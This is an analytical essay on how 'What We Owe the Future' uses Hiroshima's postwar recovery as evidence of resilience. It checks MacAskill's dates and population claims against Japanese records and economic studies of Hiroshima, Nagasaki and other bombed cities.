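# The Rebuilding of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as Evidence of Resilience in "What We Owe the Future"

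## What does "What We Owe the Future" claim about Hiroshima?

*What We Owe the Future* is a 2022 book by the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, then an associate professor at Oxford and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to help others. Its sixth chapter, "Collapse", discusses Hiroshima, where an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. Three days later, a second bomb destroyed a large part of Nagasaki. MacAskill writes that trains and streetcars were running again in Hiroshima and a bank had reopened within days, and that the city regained its earlier population within about ten years. He takes this as a sign that societies are more resilient than people expect.

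The book argues for longtermism. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, MacAskill defined this as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a sceptical review by a fellow philosopher, lists the book's three premises: people who are not yet born matter morally, their number may be very large, and what we do now can improve how they live. Anyone who accepts these premises has a particular reason to worry about disasters that would cut that future short, and so needs to know which disasters would do so.

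Extinction would plainly be permanent, but civilisational collapse might not be. MacAskill uses the term "civilisational collapse" to mean that society loses the ability to make most industrial and later technology. People live through a collapse, perhaps many millions of them, and their descendants may industrialise again. If they never do, the collapse is called unrecovered. An unrecovered collapse counts as an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

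Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten retells a puzzle that MacAskill takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a world of ten billion people, one nuclear war kills nine billion and a slightly bigger one kills everybody. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the bigger war also prevents all the lives that would have come later. Much of that difference disappears if the last billion could never rebuild. In Chapter 6, MacAskill argues that survivors probably could rebuild.

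### Where Hiroshima comes in the chapter

The chapter opens with the lasting collapse of the Roman Empire and the city of Rome in the fifth century. At its height, the empire covered more land than the European Union does today, and the city held about a million people. The city's population did not pass a million again until the 1930s, according to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, a fuller online version of the notes in the printed book.

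MacAskill then considers the whole world, where setbacks have been short. According to one World Bank series, global output has fallen in six of the years since 1960 and has always passed its previous peak within two years. Other sources list four declines in the past century: the Great Depression, the end of the Second World War, the 2009 recession and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The lead author on a study of the 1918 influenza's death toll told MacAskill's team that he did not believe world population fell even in that year.

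The Black Death was worse. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video summary of the chapter by the channel A Happier World, puts its toll at between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and around a tenth of humanity. Europe's population took two centuries to recover. Yet wages there more than doubled in the century after the plague, and MacAskill notes that some economic historians think it sped up later growth because it left more land for each worker.

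According to the same video, no collapse in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population, so there is no record of how humanity copes with losing most of its people. Hiroshima, the next example, offers a test on a small scale. The bomb had the force of fifteen thousand tonnes of TNT, against about ten tonnes for the largest conventional bomb of the war. It killed around 140,000 people in a city whose earlier population MacAskill's notes give as either 255,000 or 343,000. That share is of the same order as the higher estimates for the Black Death in Europe, but the plague left buildings standing. In Hiroshima, the blast and fire damaged or destroyed nine in ten buildings and much of the city's infrastructure, so the example bears, as the earlier ones do not, on whether people can restore power, transport and water after losing both neighbours and equipment.

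MacAskill then extends the argument to other bombed cities, citing economists' studies of Japan and Vietnam. After that, he discusses nuclear war and recovery from enormous losses of life.

The passage on rebuilding describes only Hiroshima, and none of the chapter's first seventy-five notes mentions Nagasaki. Nagasaki is included only indirectly, as one of the many Japanese cities in the research by Donald Davis and David Weinstein cited in notes 6.43 and 6.44. This makes it a useful check on the argument, because it was also hit by an atomic bomb but MacAskill did not pick it out for the speed of its recovery.

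### What the passage claims

MacAskill begins with a guess many readers would make, that Hiroshima must still be a nuclear wasteland, and replies that "nothing could be further from the truth". Alexander's review quotes most of what follows. MacAskill measures the bank's distance from the hypocentre, the point on the ground directly below the exploding bomb.

| What returned | How soon, according to MacAskill |
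|---|---|
| Electric power in some areas | within a day |
| A limited rail service | the day after the attack |
| The Bank of Japan, 380 metres from the hypocentre | within two days |
| One streetcar line | within three days |
| Water pumps | within four days |
| Power to 30% of homes | within two weeks |
| Telecommunications in some areas | within a month |
| Power to all homes the blast had not destroyed | within four months |
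| The pre-bombing population | within a decade |

Several of these claims are narrower than they sound. "Some areas" might mean the edge of the city, and the figure for all homes covers only those that the blast had not destroyed.

The population claim depends on which pre-bomb estimate is used for comparison. MacAskill's note 6.41 gives the two estimates and then a population of 357,000 for 1955. That is about 100,000 more than the lower estimate, but only 14,000 more than the higher one.

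### Two conclusions

The chapter draws on this material for two claims of very different size. Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. One bomb killed a large share of Hiroshima's people and wrecked most of its buildings.
2. Some basic services returned within days, and the population within about a decade.
3. Other heavily bombed cities recovered too.
4. Larger shocks, among them the Black Death, did not set the societies they struck back for good.
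5. So local catastrophes rarely cause lasting collapse. (Conclusion A)
6. After a global catastrophe, one that did severe damage across most of the world at once, survivors would still have tools, buildings, books, modern crops and the knowledge that farming and industry are possible.
7. So civilisation would probably recover from a global catastrophe as well. (Conclusion B)

Hiroshima supplies the first two steps and is the most vivid support for conclusion A. Rome is harder to reconcile with it. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* remarks that collapse is the rule more than the exception for local civilisations, which seems to contradict A. The two claims fit together best if A concerns sudden blows, such as a bomb or a plague, and not the failure of a state over generations. A bombed city is good evidence about sudden blows but weak evidence about slow decline.

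Conclusion B rests mainly on other evidence. MacAskill considers who and what would survive a nuclear war. In his notes, he counts at least 230,000 libraries in countries that have no mutual protection alliance with a nuclear power, and says that Australia produces several times as much food as its people eat. He also acknowledges a dispute over nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. He then supposes that 99 percent of humanity dies, which would leave about 80 million people, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC.

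MacAskill qualifies that comparison in note 6.66 of What We Owe The Future, where he credits Matthew van der Merwe with pointing out that a population that starts small may differ from one that a disaster has made small. As an illustration, MacAskill writes that he last weighed twenty kilograms at the age of six, when he was in no danger, but would surely die if his weight fell to that now.

Hiroshima therefore supports B only indirectly. A reader who learns that people ran a streetcar through the destroyed city three days after the bombing may reasonably raise their estimate of what the survivors of something worse could do. But extending this from a city to the world requires assuming that Hiroshima's people would have managed much the same without an intact country around them, and Hiroshima's recovery cannot show that.

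MacAskill was not certain of B himself. In a newspaper essay published around the time of the book's release, he wrote that an all-out nuclear war could bring civilisation down and that "we might never recover". He also noted that each of today's warheads is far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said his biggest doubt about recovery was whether people could rebuild without fossil fuels if a second catastrophe followed a first.

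### The caveats in note 6.38

MacAskill qualifies the Hiroshima passage mainly in an online note (number 6.38), where he says he "selected examples of strikingly speedy recovery" to highlight surprising feats of resilience. The dates in the passage are therefore the fastest he found and don't represent the pace of recovery across the city. Photographs taken months and years after the war still show large parts of Hiroshima in ruins, and the bomb's effects on health lasted long after the repairs. The services that returned within days were limited, and some had been outside the blast radius.

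The bank shows how much the details matter. Its concrete building stood among the rubble with large sections burnt and shattered, and the business it did in those first days came to a few withdrawals. Fire had consumed most of the account records, so the staff paid people on their word. As evidence that a financial system was working again, this is thin. As evidence that people went on trusting each other it is rather better, and that may be closer to what MacAskill wanted from the example. (His source for the withdrawals is Hiroshima's convention and visitors bureau, which has reasons of its own to tell a story of rebirth.)

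He also quotes the writer Ota Yoko, a *hibakusha* (survivor of the atomic bombings). Several years after the blast, Ota described a noodle shop tilting on a mound of earth beside an unfinished road, with bodies and wreckage still underneath.

The rest of the note discusses sources. Many writers on Hiroshima take a side on whether the United States was right to use the bomb, and MacAskill describes distortions by both camps, including an early American campaign to deny the bomb's lingering effects. For events in the city, he relied instead on survivors' accounts, photographs, Japanese official reports and research on urban reconstruction. He adds that the speed of recovery was not a main point of dispute.

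These admissions don't affect the population figure. They considerably weaken the evidence from the day-by-day dates, because a list of the quickest restarts doesn't show how long most residents waited for water or light. The list can still support the weaker claim that some work resumed almost at once.

### How the example travelled

The printed book and the e-book contain only an abbreviated selection of the notes, so the passage was likely to reach more people than the full set of caveats. Alexander's review brought the passage to a large audience. He quoted its qualifying words, that rail service was "limited" and that power reached only "some areas", but he did not include MacAskill's warning about his choice of examples or mention the burnt ledgers.

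Alexander also used the example as evidence for conclusion B, whereas the book used it for conclusion A. His review on Astral Codex Ten places the Hiroshima passage straight after the question of whether the remaining one percent could rebuild if a catastrophe killed 99 percent of humanity. Alexander writes that MacAskill thinks so, "partly because of the indomitable human spirit", and quotes the passage as an illustration. He was probably not relying much on Hiroshima himself, since his tone is light and he goes on to "good factual reasons", such as the survival of highly bred crop seeds. Still, someone who knew the book only from his review would think that MacAskill had offered the city as a direct answer to the question about the whole world.

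A Happier World followed the chapter's order more closely. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* presents Hiroshima among the historical cases, and its argument for recovery after a 99 percent loss relies on leftover machines, stored knowledge and skilled survivors. But it introduces Hiroshima, just after the Black Death, with the line "Humanity has survived a few really dangerous and grim events like these". The plague struck a large part of the world, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima never threatened humanity's survival. The script also shortens the claims, saying that a bank, a limited rail service and water pumps were running within a few days, that the population recovered within a decade, and that Hiroshima is now a thriving city of 1.2 million. It leaves out the disagreement over the baseline and all of note 6.38's caveats except "limited", which it applies only to the trains.

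## How quickly did Hiroshima and Nagasaki recover?

### What the bombs destroyed

The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful, at about 21,000 tonnes of TNT against 15,000 for the Hiroshima bomb, but Hiroshima lost far more people and buildings. *Hiroshima's Path to Reconstruction* (2026), an official history by Hiroshima Prefecture and the City of Hiroshima, counts 76,327 buildings in the city just before the attack. Blast and fire destroyed or burnt 70,147 of them, about 92 percent, and reduced around 40 percent of the city's usable land to ashes. By the end of 1945, about 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, give or take 10,000 in each city.

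Around 350,000 people, including soldiers and commuters, were in Hiroshima when the bomb fell, and about two in five of them were dead by the end of 1945. Nagasaki had 252,630 residents at the 1940 census. If its population was the same in 1945, the bomb killed nearly three in ten.

Much of the difference came from the terrain. Hiroshima stands on a flat river delta, and the bomb exploded about 600 metres above the city centre. According to Hiroshima Prefecture's *Hiroshima before the atomic bombing as a military capital*, the blast swept the whole city in about ten seconds and flattened every wooden building within two kilometres. Half an hour later, a firestorm covered the city.

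Nagasaki lies around a narrow bay, with mountains of 400 to 500 metres on all sides. The bomb exploded over a valley in the north, and ridges shielded much of the rest of the city. The City of Nagasaki's *長崎市の概要*, an overview of the city, lists this terrain among the factors that determined the pattern of damage, because it affected the spread of blast, fire and radiation in complicated ways. A popular article, *Hiroshima and Nagasaki the aftermath*, adds that there was too little fuel for a firestorm like Hiroshima's. It says 22.7 percent of Nagasaki's buildings were destroyed, compared with 92 percent in Hiroshima. The Hiroshima figure also includes badly damaged buildings, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. Nagasaki had less to rebuild, so a quick recovery there is less surprising.

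### How soon services returned in Hiroshima

Japanese records support most of MacAskill's dates for Hiroshima, and he could have put two of them earlier. The problem is that some of these services restarted on a small scale.

MacAskill writes that a limited rail service was running the day after the attack. *50 Days until Hiroshima Summit from May 19 through 21*, a feature by Tanaka and Mizukawa in the local newspaper, the Chugoku Shimbun, reports that a rescue train ran between Hiroshima and the town of Saijo on 6 August, the day of the attack. The City of Hiroshima's *Postwar Hiroshima* says trains ran that day only to and from nearby stations with less damage. The line to the port of Ujina reopened on 7 August and the main line on 8 August, on a single track. The trains took injured people out and brought others in to search for their families.

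Water also came back sooner than MacAskill states. The purification plant, 2.5 kilometres from the hypocentre, suffered little damage, and its staff had backup pumps working on the afternoon of the bombing. MacAskill's figure of four days matches the restart of full pumping on 10 August. But pipes leaked all over the burnt city, and workers did not get water to its outer edges until April 1946. In November 1945, people in makeshift huts had to drink ground water, according to *Restarting from Ruins*, a history from Hiroshima for Global Peace, a joint project of the prefecture and the city.

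#### The streetcars

The streetcar company restarted so quickly partly because it had equipment outside the centre. The bomb damaged 108 of its 123 cars and 94 of its 102 kilometres of power line, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Streetcars Come Back to Life in the Hypocenter*. But the company had moved some cars to a suburban line that had only minor damage, and could draw power from a substation on that line, at Hatsukaichi.

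Employees and an army signals unit repaired one track between Koi, in the west of the city, and Nishi-Temmacho. They made a test run on 8 August, and the next day two coupled cars shuttled passengers along the track. People without money rode free. One conductor, Satoko Sasaguchi, was 14, and three days earlier a collapsing building had trapped her in her school dormitory. She told Tanaka and Mizukawa that some passengers looked very pleased and thanked her.

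The line reached the downtown district of Hatchobori on 7 September and Hiroshima Station on 11 October. Only about ten cars were fit to run in the weeks after the surrender, and some had boards in place of window glass. On 17 September a typhoon washed away streetcar bridges that had withstood the atomic blast. The City of Hiroshima describes the route between Koi and the station as fully restored in October, but Mizukawa, in *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945*, explains that a bridge was still down and passengers crossed the Tenma River by ferry. (Accounts also differ by a month on when cars from Ujina reached the central junction again, with some giving 12 September and Mizukawa 12 October.)

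Other lines stayed shut until 1947 or 1948. The last reopened in June 1952, on a new route that suited the city's road plans. MacAskill's figure of three days is accurate for one short shuttle, but the whole network took almost seven years to reopen.

#### Electricity

MacAskill's claim that power was restored to 30 percent of homes within two weeks needs the biggest correction. The City of Hiroshima gives the same percentage for 20 August, but as a share of "the houses that remained in the city". That excludes most of Hiroshima's homes, which had burnt down.

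The share of all prewar homes with power on 20 August was certainly well under 30 percent, but the exact number is hard to work out. Subtracting the 70,147 wrecked buildings from the total leaves only 6,180, but a November survey found 137,197 people living in the outer districts that had escaped the fires. They can't all have fitted into 6,180 buildings, so the official count of losses must include many damaged houses where people went on living.

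The later date has the same problem. Tanaka and Mizukawa write that by the end of November, every house remaining in the city could have light. On 6 December the Chugoku Shimbun printed an essay by a fifth-grade boy whose father had built the family a hut. The boy wrote that they had no electricity and burned wood for light. He may have written it some weeks earlier, but a new hut was not a house that had survived the bomb, so a family living in one could easily be missing from the statistics for restored power. Even people with a connection had frequent blackouts.

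Electricity returned first to Ujina, which had not burned. This happened on 7 August according to the newspaper and on 8 August according to the city. MacAskill's "within a day" fits the earlier date.

#### Telephones, the bank and gas

MacAskill also says that some areas had telecommunications within a month. That may be right, but important gaps remained. When the typhoon arrived six weeks after the bomb, the telephone line to the weather observatory was still out of order from bomb damage, and officials had no system for warning the public by radio. The storm left 2,012 people dead or missing across the prefecture.

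The Bank of Japan is the weakest example of quick recovery on the list, since only a counter paying out cash on trust reopened after two days. The branch resumed fuller business later, and by the end of December it was compiling economic reports again. In one of them, it noted that a public agency had promised 3,500 houses that year but had built only a few, "just for show".

MacAskill's list omits gas, which wasn't restored until 11 April 1946, eight months after the bomb, and then only to 235 households in the less damaged south. Including it would leave a different impression, which is the problem with picking the fastest cases, as MacAskill admits he did.

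### Did the population return within a decade?

Whether Hiroshima regained its population in ten years depends on which of at least four earlier population figures serves as the baseline.

| Baseline for Hiroshima | People | When the city had passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pre-bomb estimate in MacAskill's notes | 255,000 | By June 1950, when it had 280,000 |
| Government count, February 1944 | 343,034 | By 1955, when it had 357,000 |
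| Prewar level used in the city's histories | 410,000 | 1958 |
| Wartime peak, 1942 | 419,182 | After 1955, and by 1964, when it had 500,000 |

The higher estimate in MacAskill's notes, 343,000, is evidently the February 1944 count. The 1942 peak comes from the New World Encyclopedia, which is not a strong source, but it is roughly consistent with the 410,000 that Hiroshima for Global Peace gives as the highest prewar level. Hiroshima for Global Peace puts the 1955 population at 370,000, while MacAskill's notes put it at 357,000. Both figures are above 343,000 and below 410,000, so the choice between them doesn't change the result.

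MacAskill's claim is therefore true by the first two baselines but false by the others. The City of Hiroshima dates the recovery to April 1958, nearly thirteen years after the bomb, when population and industrial output had both passed their prewar levels.

Each baseline has a bias. If the 1942 figure is right, Hiroshima lost about 76,000 people before February 1944, so measuring from the peak attributes to the bomb some departures that had other causes. But many of those people would presumably have come home in peacetime, whether or not the city was bombed, so a count taken while they were away understates the city's normal population. The 1944 count better reflects who lived in Hiroshima shortly before the attack, while 410,000 is closer to its normal size. "Ten to thirteen years" would be a fair summary. The 255,000 estimate, which gives a recovery in under five years, is hard to reconcile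 with the 350,000 people in the city on the day of the bombing, unless soldiers, commuters and others without a registered home there made up most of the difference.

### Nagasaki's population

Nagasaki's figures are easier to check because *人口*, the population chapter of the city's 2000 census report, lists the city's area beside each population count.

| Census | Population of Nagasaki | Area (km²) |
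|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 252,630 | 90.54 |
| 1947 | 198,522 | 90.54 |
| 1950 | 241,805 | 90.54 |
| 1955 | 303,724 | 121.32 |
| 1960 | 344,153 | 121.32 |

Nagasaki's area grew by a third between the 1950 and 1955 censuses. In January and February 1955 the city absorbed three villages, Fukahori, Fukuda and Himi, which together had 14,990 people, according to the City of Nagasaki. Without them, the 1955 population would have been about 288,700, still 14 percent above the 1940 level. If the population grew steadily between the two censuses, it passed its 1940 level in late 1951, about six years after the bomb.

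That date could be too early, because the city's series jumps from 1940 to 1947 and omits a possible wartime peak, as well as the low point after the bombing. Japan's government also counted people in February 1944 and November 1945, but those surveys were not censuses. A separate city table gives a population of 268,945 for April 1938, which is higher than the 1940 census figure, but the 1955 population is higher still, with or without the villages. So Nagasaki probably recovered within a decade, and by a wider margin than Hiroshima.

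Boundary changes may have added to Hiroshima's population too, as the villages did to Nagasaki's, but Hiroshima's official histories don't give the city's area alongside its population. By MacAskill's numbers, Hiroshima had only 14,000 more people in 1955 than in 1944. If boundary changes had added as many people to Hiroshima as they did to Nagasaki in 1955, they would account for the whole increase. The increase is larger if the 370,000 figure is used.

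### Survivors and newcomers

Many of the people who repopulated Hiroshima had not been there when the bomb fell. They included returning evacuees and soldiers, Japanese civilians arriving from overseas, and people who moved in from elsewhere. When the population reached 500,000 in 1964, about 80 percent of residents were not survivors of the bombing. Population totals include both survivors and newcomers, so judging how well the survivors recovered requires other evidence.

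In the first winter the main worry was food. The Chugoku Shimbun surveyed 1,000 residents in December 1945, and 86 percent said starvation was imminent. The staple food ration had fallen from about 345 grams a day during the war to 315, and people made up the difference on black markets or by selling what they owned. The following summer was worse. In June 1946 the city held a tasting of edible wild grasses and fried pond frogs outside the station, and the mayor asked residents who had land or relatives in the countryside to move there temporarily. From July the authorities suspended rations for three days every month.

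That July the city examined 19,800 schoolchildren. Boys were on average 5.5 centimetres shorter than in a 1940 survey, and girls 3 centimetres shorter. Health officials blamed both poor food and the bomb, but we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. All of Japan was short of food in 1946, so Hiroshima would have suffered much of this hunger even without the bomb. Still, the city could not feed its residents in the year after streetcar service resumed. Supplies did not begin to improve until around the start of 1948, and late that year 82 percent of residents still thought the ration too small.

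#### Shacks

Housing took far longer to recover. In the mid-1950s Hiroshima was still short of about 13,000 homes, and people built shacks on riverbanks and on land that planners had set aside for parks. Some of them had already rebuilt once, but had nowhere to go after the city redrew its streets and plots and made many owners tear down their new houses and move.

In 1958 Hiroshima celebrated its recovery with an exposition that drew some 880,000 visits. In 1966 officials counted 6,256 families in 63 shack settlements, known as "A-bomb slums". Assuming four people per family, about 25,000 people lived in them, or one resident in twenty. Survivors made up a third of the households, so the bomb was only part of the cause of the slums. The largest settlement, in the Moto-machi district near the hypocentre, burned repeatedly, and a fire in July 1967 destroyed 149 houses. The authorities began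 replacing it with high-rise flats in 1969 and finished in 1978, twenty years after the population had recovered. The City of Hiroshima treats the completion of the flats as the end of postwar reconstruction.

#### Illness and discrimination

The bomb disabled Hiroshima's medical services when people most needed them. Only 28 of the city's 298 physicians were uninjured, according to Hiroshima Prefecture and the City of Hiroshima. People with no visible wounds fell ill after a few days and died. Others entered the city to help or to look for relatives and became sick because radioactive material remained on the ground.

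Survivors could suffer poor health for years, along with anxiety about what might come next. The City of Hiroshima describes strangers staring at survivors' keloids (raised burn scars) and lists discrimination among their hardships. In 1952, young women with such scars were travelling to Tokyo and Osaka for treatment. Local doctors and officials set up free medical examinations in Hiroshima the next year, but survivors of the two bombings had no national right to free treatment until a 1957 law. That law covered only medical care, and allowances to help with living costs followed in 1968.

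Many Koreans were in Hiroshima in 1945, some as conscripted workers, and those who went home waited decades for help under the Japanese laws. The government began paying them allowances only in 2003, after survivors sued. People caught in the radioactive "black rain" outside the officially recognised zone had to wait until the rules changed in 2022, and some are still in court. In March 2025 there were 99,130 recognised survivors living in Japan, and their average age was 86.

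## Why did the two cities recover, and did other bombed cities?

### The causes historians give

Air raids burned more than 200 Japanese municipalities. In November 1945 the government set up a War Damage Reconstruction Agency, which ran projects in 115 of the worst-hit cities. According to Hiroshima Prefecture and the City of Hiroshima, Hiroshima was at first treated like the rest. The main tool was land readjustment, in which planners redraw plots and owners give up some land for roads and parks. In Hiroshima it covered about 1,060 hectares.

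Hiroshima had very little money for any of this. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi 2024), an economic study of the city's recovery, puts its 1947 reconstruction budget at 0.56 billion yen, about 2.5 percent of the estimated total. To raise funds, the prefecture held two lotteries, and someone proposed a racecourse.

From November 1948 Hiroshima's mayor, Shinzo Hamai, lobbied the occupation authorities and parliament for a special law. Both houses passed the Hiroshima Peace Memorial City Construction Law unanimously in May 1949, local voters approved it in a referendum, and it took effect on 6 August. It brought extra state aid and let the government give state property to the city, which helped because Hiroshima had a lot of former army land. A parallel law that year gave Nagasaki similar help as an "international cultural city". But the occupation authorities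 imposed austerity in 1949, and Hiroshima had to scale back its rebuilding plan.

Help from the surrounding region came much earlier. Rescue teams arrived from neighbouring prefectures and from as far away as Osaka. Hamai, then head of the city's rationing section, handed out rice balls and dried bread from the countryside and asked army units for whatever supplies had not burned, as the City of Hiroshima describes. In September the Red Cross doctor Marcel Junod brought about 15 tonnes of American medical supplies.

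Overseas donations followed, many from emigrants. People in Hawaii with roots in Hiroshima sent $110,000 between 1948 and 1951. At the 1949 exchange rate, that was about 40 million yen, or roughly 7 percent of the city's reconstruction budget for 1947.

Hiroshima's big factories also survived with relatively little damage because they stood four kilometres or more from the hypocentre, though the bomb destroyed small workshops in the centre. Private companies took over former military plants. From June 1950 the Korean War brought orders for vehicles and canned food, and in 1952 the end of an occupation ban on building new ships revived the shipyards. The *2023 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* of a Japanese project on the city's postwar economy found that light industries such as food processing, rather than the usually emphasised shipbuilding and cars, led the recovery until heavy industry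 re-established itself in the mid-1950s.

The official history also points to Japan's political and legal continuity. The occupation left the central and local administration and the police largely in place, the civil code stayed in force, and no civil war or revolution followed the surrender. Hiroshima's officials could therefore start rebuilding without first having to create new state institutions.

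Some of these causes came too late to explain the early recovery. Manufacturing employment in the prefecture was back at its prewar level by 1948, before the special law. The city's population had doubled from its November 1945 level by June 1950, when the Korean War began. The law and the war boom probably helped Hiroshima keep growing, but many people had already come back.

### How Davis and Weinstein measured recovery

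The history of one city can't show which causes mattered, because the possible causes all acted at once. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) compares 303 Japanese cities. It is the main research behind MacAskill's claim that other bombed cities recovered too, and it partly addresses the weakness he admits in note 6.38, because Davis and Weinstein didn't choose the cities for their fast recovery.

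The two economists wanted to know why some places are crowded and others empty, and they used the bombing to test three theories.

- **Random growth.** Cities grow by a series of accidents. A city that loses a third of its people has no tendency to get them back, so the loss is permanent.
- **Locational fundamentals.** Places have lasting advantages, such as a harbour, river or plain. The harbour is still there after the fire, so people return.
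- **Increasing returns, or agglomeration.** People and firms gain from being near many others. This theory allows either outcome. A damaged city might attract people back, or a big enough blow might send them to a rival city for good.

The bombing made a good test because it was severe, uneven and brief. Most of the destruction fell within the last five months of the war. Kyoto was almost untouched, Sapporo was largely out of the bombers' range, and the Americans spared Niigata and Kokura because they were possible atomic targets. They bombed Nagasaki only because cloud hid Kokura on the day of the attack.

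#### The regression

Davis and Weinstein worked with each city's share of the total population. Write s for the natural logarithm of that share, a for the city's normal level and e for its temporary deviation from normal:

s(t) = a + e(t)

e(t+1) = ρ × e(t) + v(t+1)

Here v is a new shock, such as a bombing raid, and ρ is the fraction of an old shock that lasts into the next period. The damage is permanent if ρ is 1 and gone by the next period if ρ is 0.

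Subtracting one period from the next shows that a city's growth after a shock equals (ρ − 1) times the shock, plus terms unrelated to the shock. So Davis and Weinstein regressed growth from 1947 to 1960 on growth from 1940 to 1947. The coefficient estimates ρ − 1, where 0 means no recovery and −1 means full recovery.

City populations also changed between 1940 and 1947 for reasons other than bombing. A city that had grown unusually fast in the 1930s, for example, might have shrunk anyway. The economists therefore used two instruments, deaths per head and destroyed buildings per head, to isolate the part of each city's wartime growth that the bombing could explain. Together these accounted for 41 percent of the variation. Destroyed buildings accounted for most of this, because few cities lost more than a small percentage of their people.

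#### The results

If a city had 1 percent of the population before the war and bombing lowered its log share by 0.30, its share would fall to 0.74 percent. The table shows how much it would then regain under each estimate, compared with a similar city that escaped the bombing.

| Period of recovery | Coefficient | Standard error | Log share regained | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–60 | −1.048 | 0.097 | 0.31 | 1.01% |
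| 1947–60, allowing for prewar growth | −0.759 | 0.094 | 0.23 | 0.93% |
| 1947–65, allowing for prewar growth | −1.027 | 0.163 | 0.31 | 1.01% |

In the first estimate, the typical city had completely recovered its relative size by 1960. The second estimate accounts for each city's growth from 1925 to 1940, because American bombers may have hit fast-growing cities hardest, in which case some of the rebound would be the old growth resuming. With this adjustment, the recovery by 1960 drops to about three-quarters. The third estimate keeps the adjustment and extends the period to 1965, when recovery again looks complete.

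The second estimate is the safer one for 1960. Its range of two standard errors either side, from −0.57 to −0.95, excludes full recovery by that date. The same range for 1965 is much wider, from −0.70 to −1.35. The best single estimate is complete recovery within twenty years, but a lasting loss of up to 30 percent of the shock would also fit the data.

Twenty years is longer than the decade MacAskill gives for Hiroshima's population to recover. Japan's population was growing, so a city that had only regained its old population still had a smaller share of the national total than before.

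### Halving every city at once

Suppose a disaster kills half the people in every Japanese city and half of those in the countryside. A city that had 1 percent of the population still has 1 percent, so its log share does not change. The share stays the same whether the country recovers in ten years or never does, so someone who had only the shares could not tell that a disaster had happened.

Davis and Weinstein measured whether bombed cities caught up with the others, not whether Japan as a whole recovered, so their method can't detect a national collapse. Other evidence shows that Japan did recover. The method's blindness to national collapse also limits what we can learn from their results about a worldwide disaster.

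The regression can show only what made one city recover faster than another. It cannot detect causes of recovery that helped all cities equally, such as a stable currency or a working police force, because these do not change the cities' shares.

### Did reconstruction money matter?

That limit bears on the study's most surprising result, which is that government reconstruction spending had little effect in Davis and Weinstein's regression. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960, and the spending explained less than one percentage point of that growth. The sums were small and often went to other places. The four places that received the most per head were small northern cities that American bombers had never targeted.

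This seems to contradict the official history, which credits the 1949 law with speeding up the reconstruction. The disagreement is partly about what counts as recovery. Land readjustment and new parks changed the kind of city Hiroshima became, but the regression measures only its population. Transfers of army land may not show up as spending. Budget figures would also leave out the moral support that, according to the official history, the law gave residents by assuring them that the national government was watching over them.

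But the economists give the better answer to the narrower question of why people came back. Takeda and Yamagishi report that Hiroshima provided only 3,000 public housing units between 1945 and 1950, after the bomb wrecked more than 70,000 buildings. Most of those who returned in these years must have found or built their own shelter. The state helped more by keeping order and protecting property than by spending money on Hiroshima.

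### Why Davis and Weinstein single out the atomic-bombed cities

The populations of Japan's bombed cities fell mostly because people fled. In the 144 cities with recorded casualties, deaths averaged only 1 percent of the population. Davis and Weinstein recognised that this might explain their results, since refugees may simply have gone home to their families and friends, whether or not the city had any advantages.

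"Bones, Bombs, and Break Points" uses Hiroshima and Nagasaki to answer the objection that bombed cities recovered only because their residents came back. It estimates that the bombs immediately killed 20.8 percent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's, and notes that these figures are too low. Newcomers had to replace the dead, but they had reasons to stay away, since many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors. The two cities were also only the eighth and twelfth largest in Japan in 1940, and others of similar size nearby could have absorbed their people. Yet both returned to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly than other cities.

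This is good evidence that more than homesickness caused the recovery, but it is weaker than the main regression because it consists of two cities plotted on a graph. Births must also have replaced some of the dead, and returning evacuees and soldiers account for part of the growth.

Davis and Weinstein conclude that locational fundamentals set the basic pattern of where people live, while increasing returns affect how concentrated they are. They support this with a much longer record, in which regions that were densely populated in 725 still tended to be in 1998, with a rank correlation of 0.71, although Japan's population had grown more than 25-fold. Hiroshima's site on a river delta by the sea fits this explanation.

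### Why people returned to the centre of Hiroshima

Hiroshima's location on a delta can explain why there is a city there, but not easily why people rebuilt the centre in the same spot. Most of the city lay within six kilometres of the centre, on similar flat land, and the outskirts had survived. By November 1945 the areas more than three kilometres from the hypocentre held 42 percent more people than before the bombing. A new centre could have grown on the outskirts while the old one stayed empty.

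Takeda and Yamagishi examined why this did not happen. They digitised old records for 174 city blocks and found that by 1950 the destroyed centre was again the city's main hub. Yamagishi (2026) lists the study as forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

They ran a regression much like Davis and Weinstein's, comparing each block's growth in population density from 1945 to 1950 with its change from 1936 to 1945. The coefficient was −0.712. Because the figures are logarithms, this means that a block that had lost 90 percent of its density would be back at only about half its former level by 1950, relative to a block whose density had not changed. They argue that the shortfall partly reflects a move to the suburbs that had begun before the war. When they allowed for differences such as altitude, distance to water and prewar trends, the estimates ranged from −0.74 to −0.90.

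Since such features did not explain the return, Takeda and Yamagishi built a model in which people choose where to live and work based partly on how they expect each district to change. Busier districts in the model are more productive and more pleasant to live in. They estimated the strength of these agglomeration effects from where people lived and worked between 1955 and 1975. The model then reproduced the city of 1950, but when they removed the agglomeration effects, the centre did not recover.

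The model also has a second solution, in which the centre stays thinly populated. If everyone expects the centre to revive, moving there makes sense and it does revive. If nobody expects it to, nobody moves, and they turn out to be right as well. Early on, a rumour held that nothing would grow in Hiroshima for 75 years. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest several things that could have changed people's minds:

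- The city had published a recovery plan, even though it couldn't afford most of it.
- Owners kept their legal rights to burnt plots.
- The tram network and the ruined castle still marked where the centre had been.

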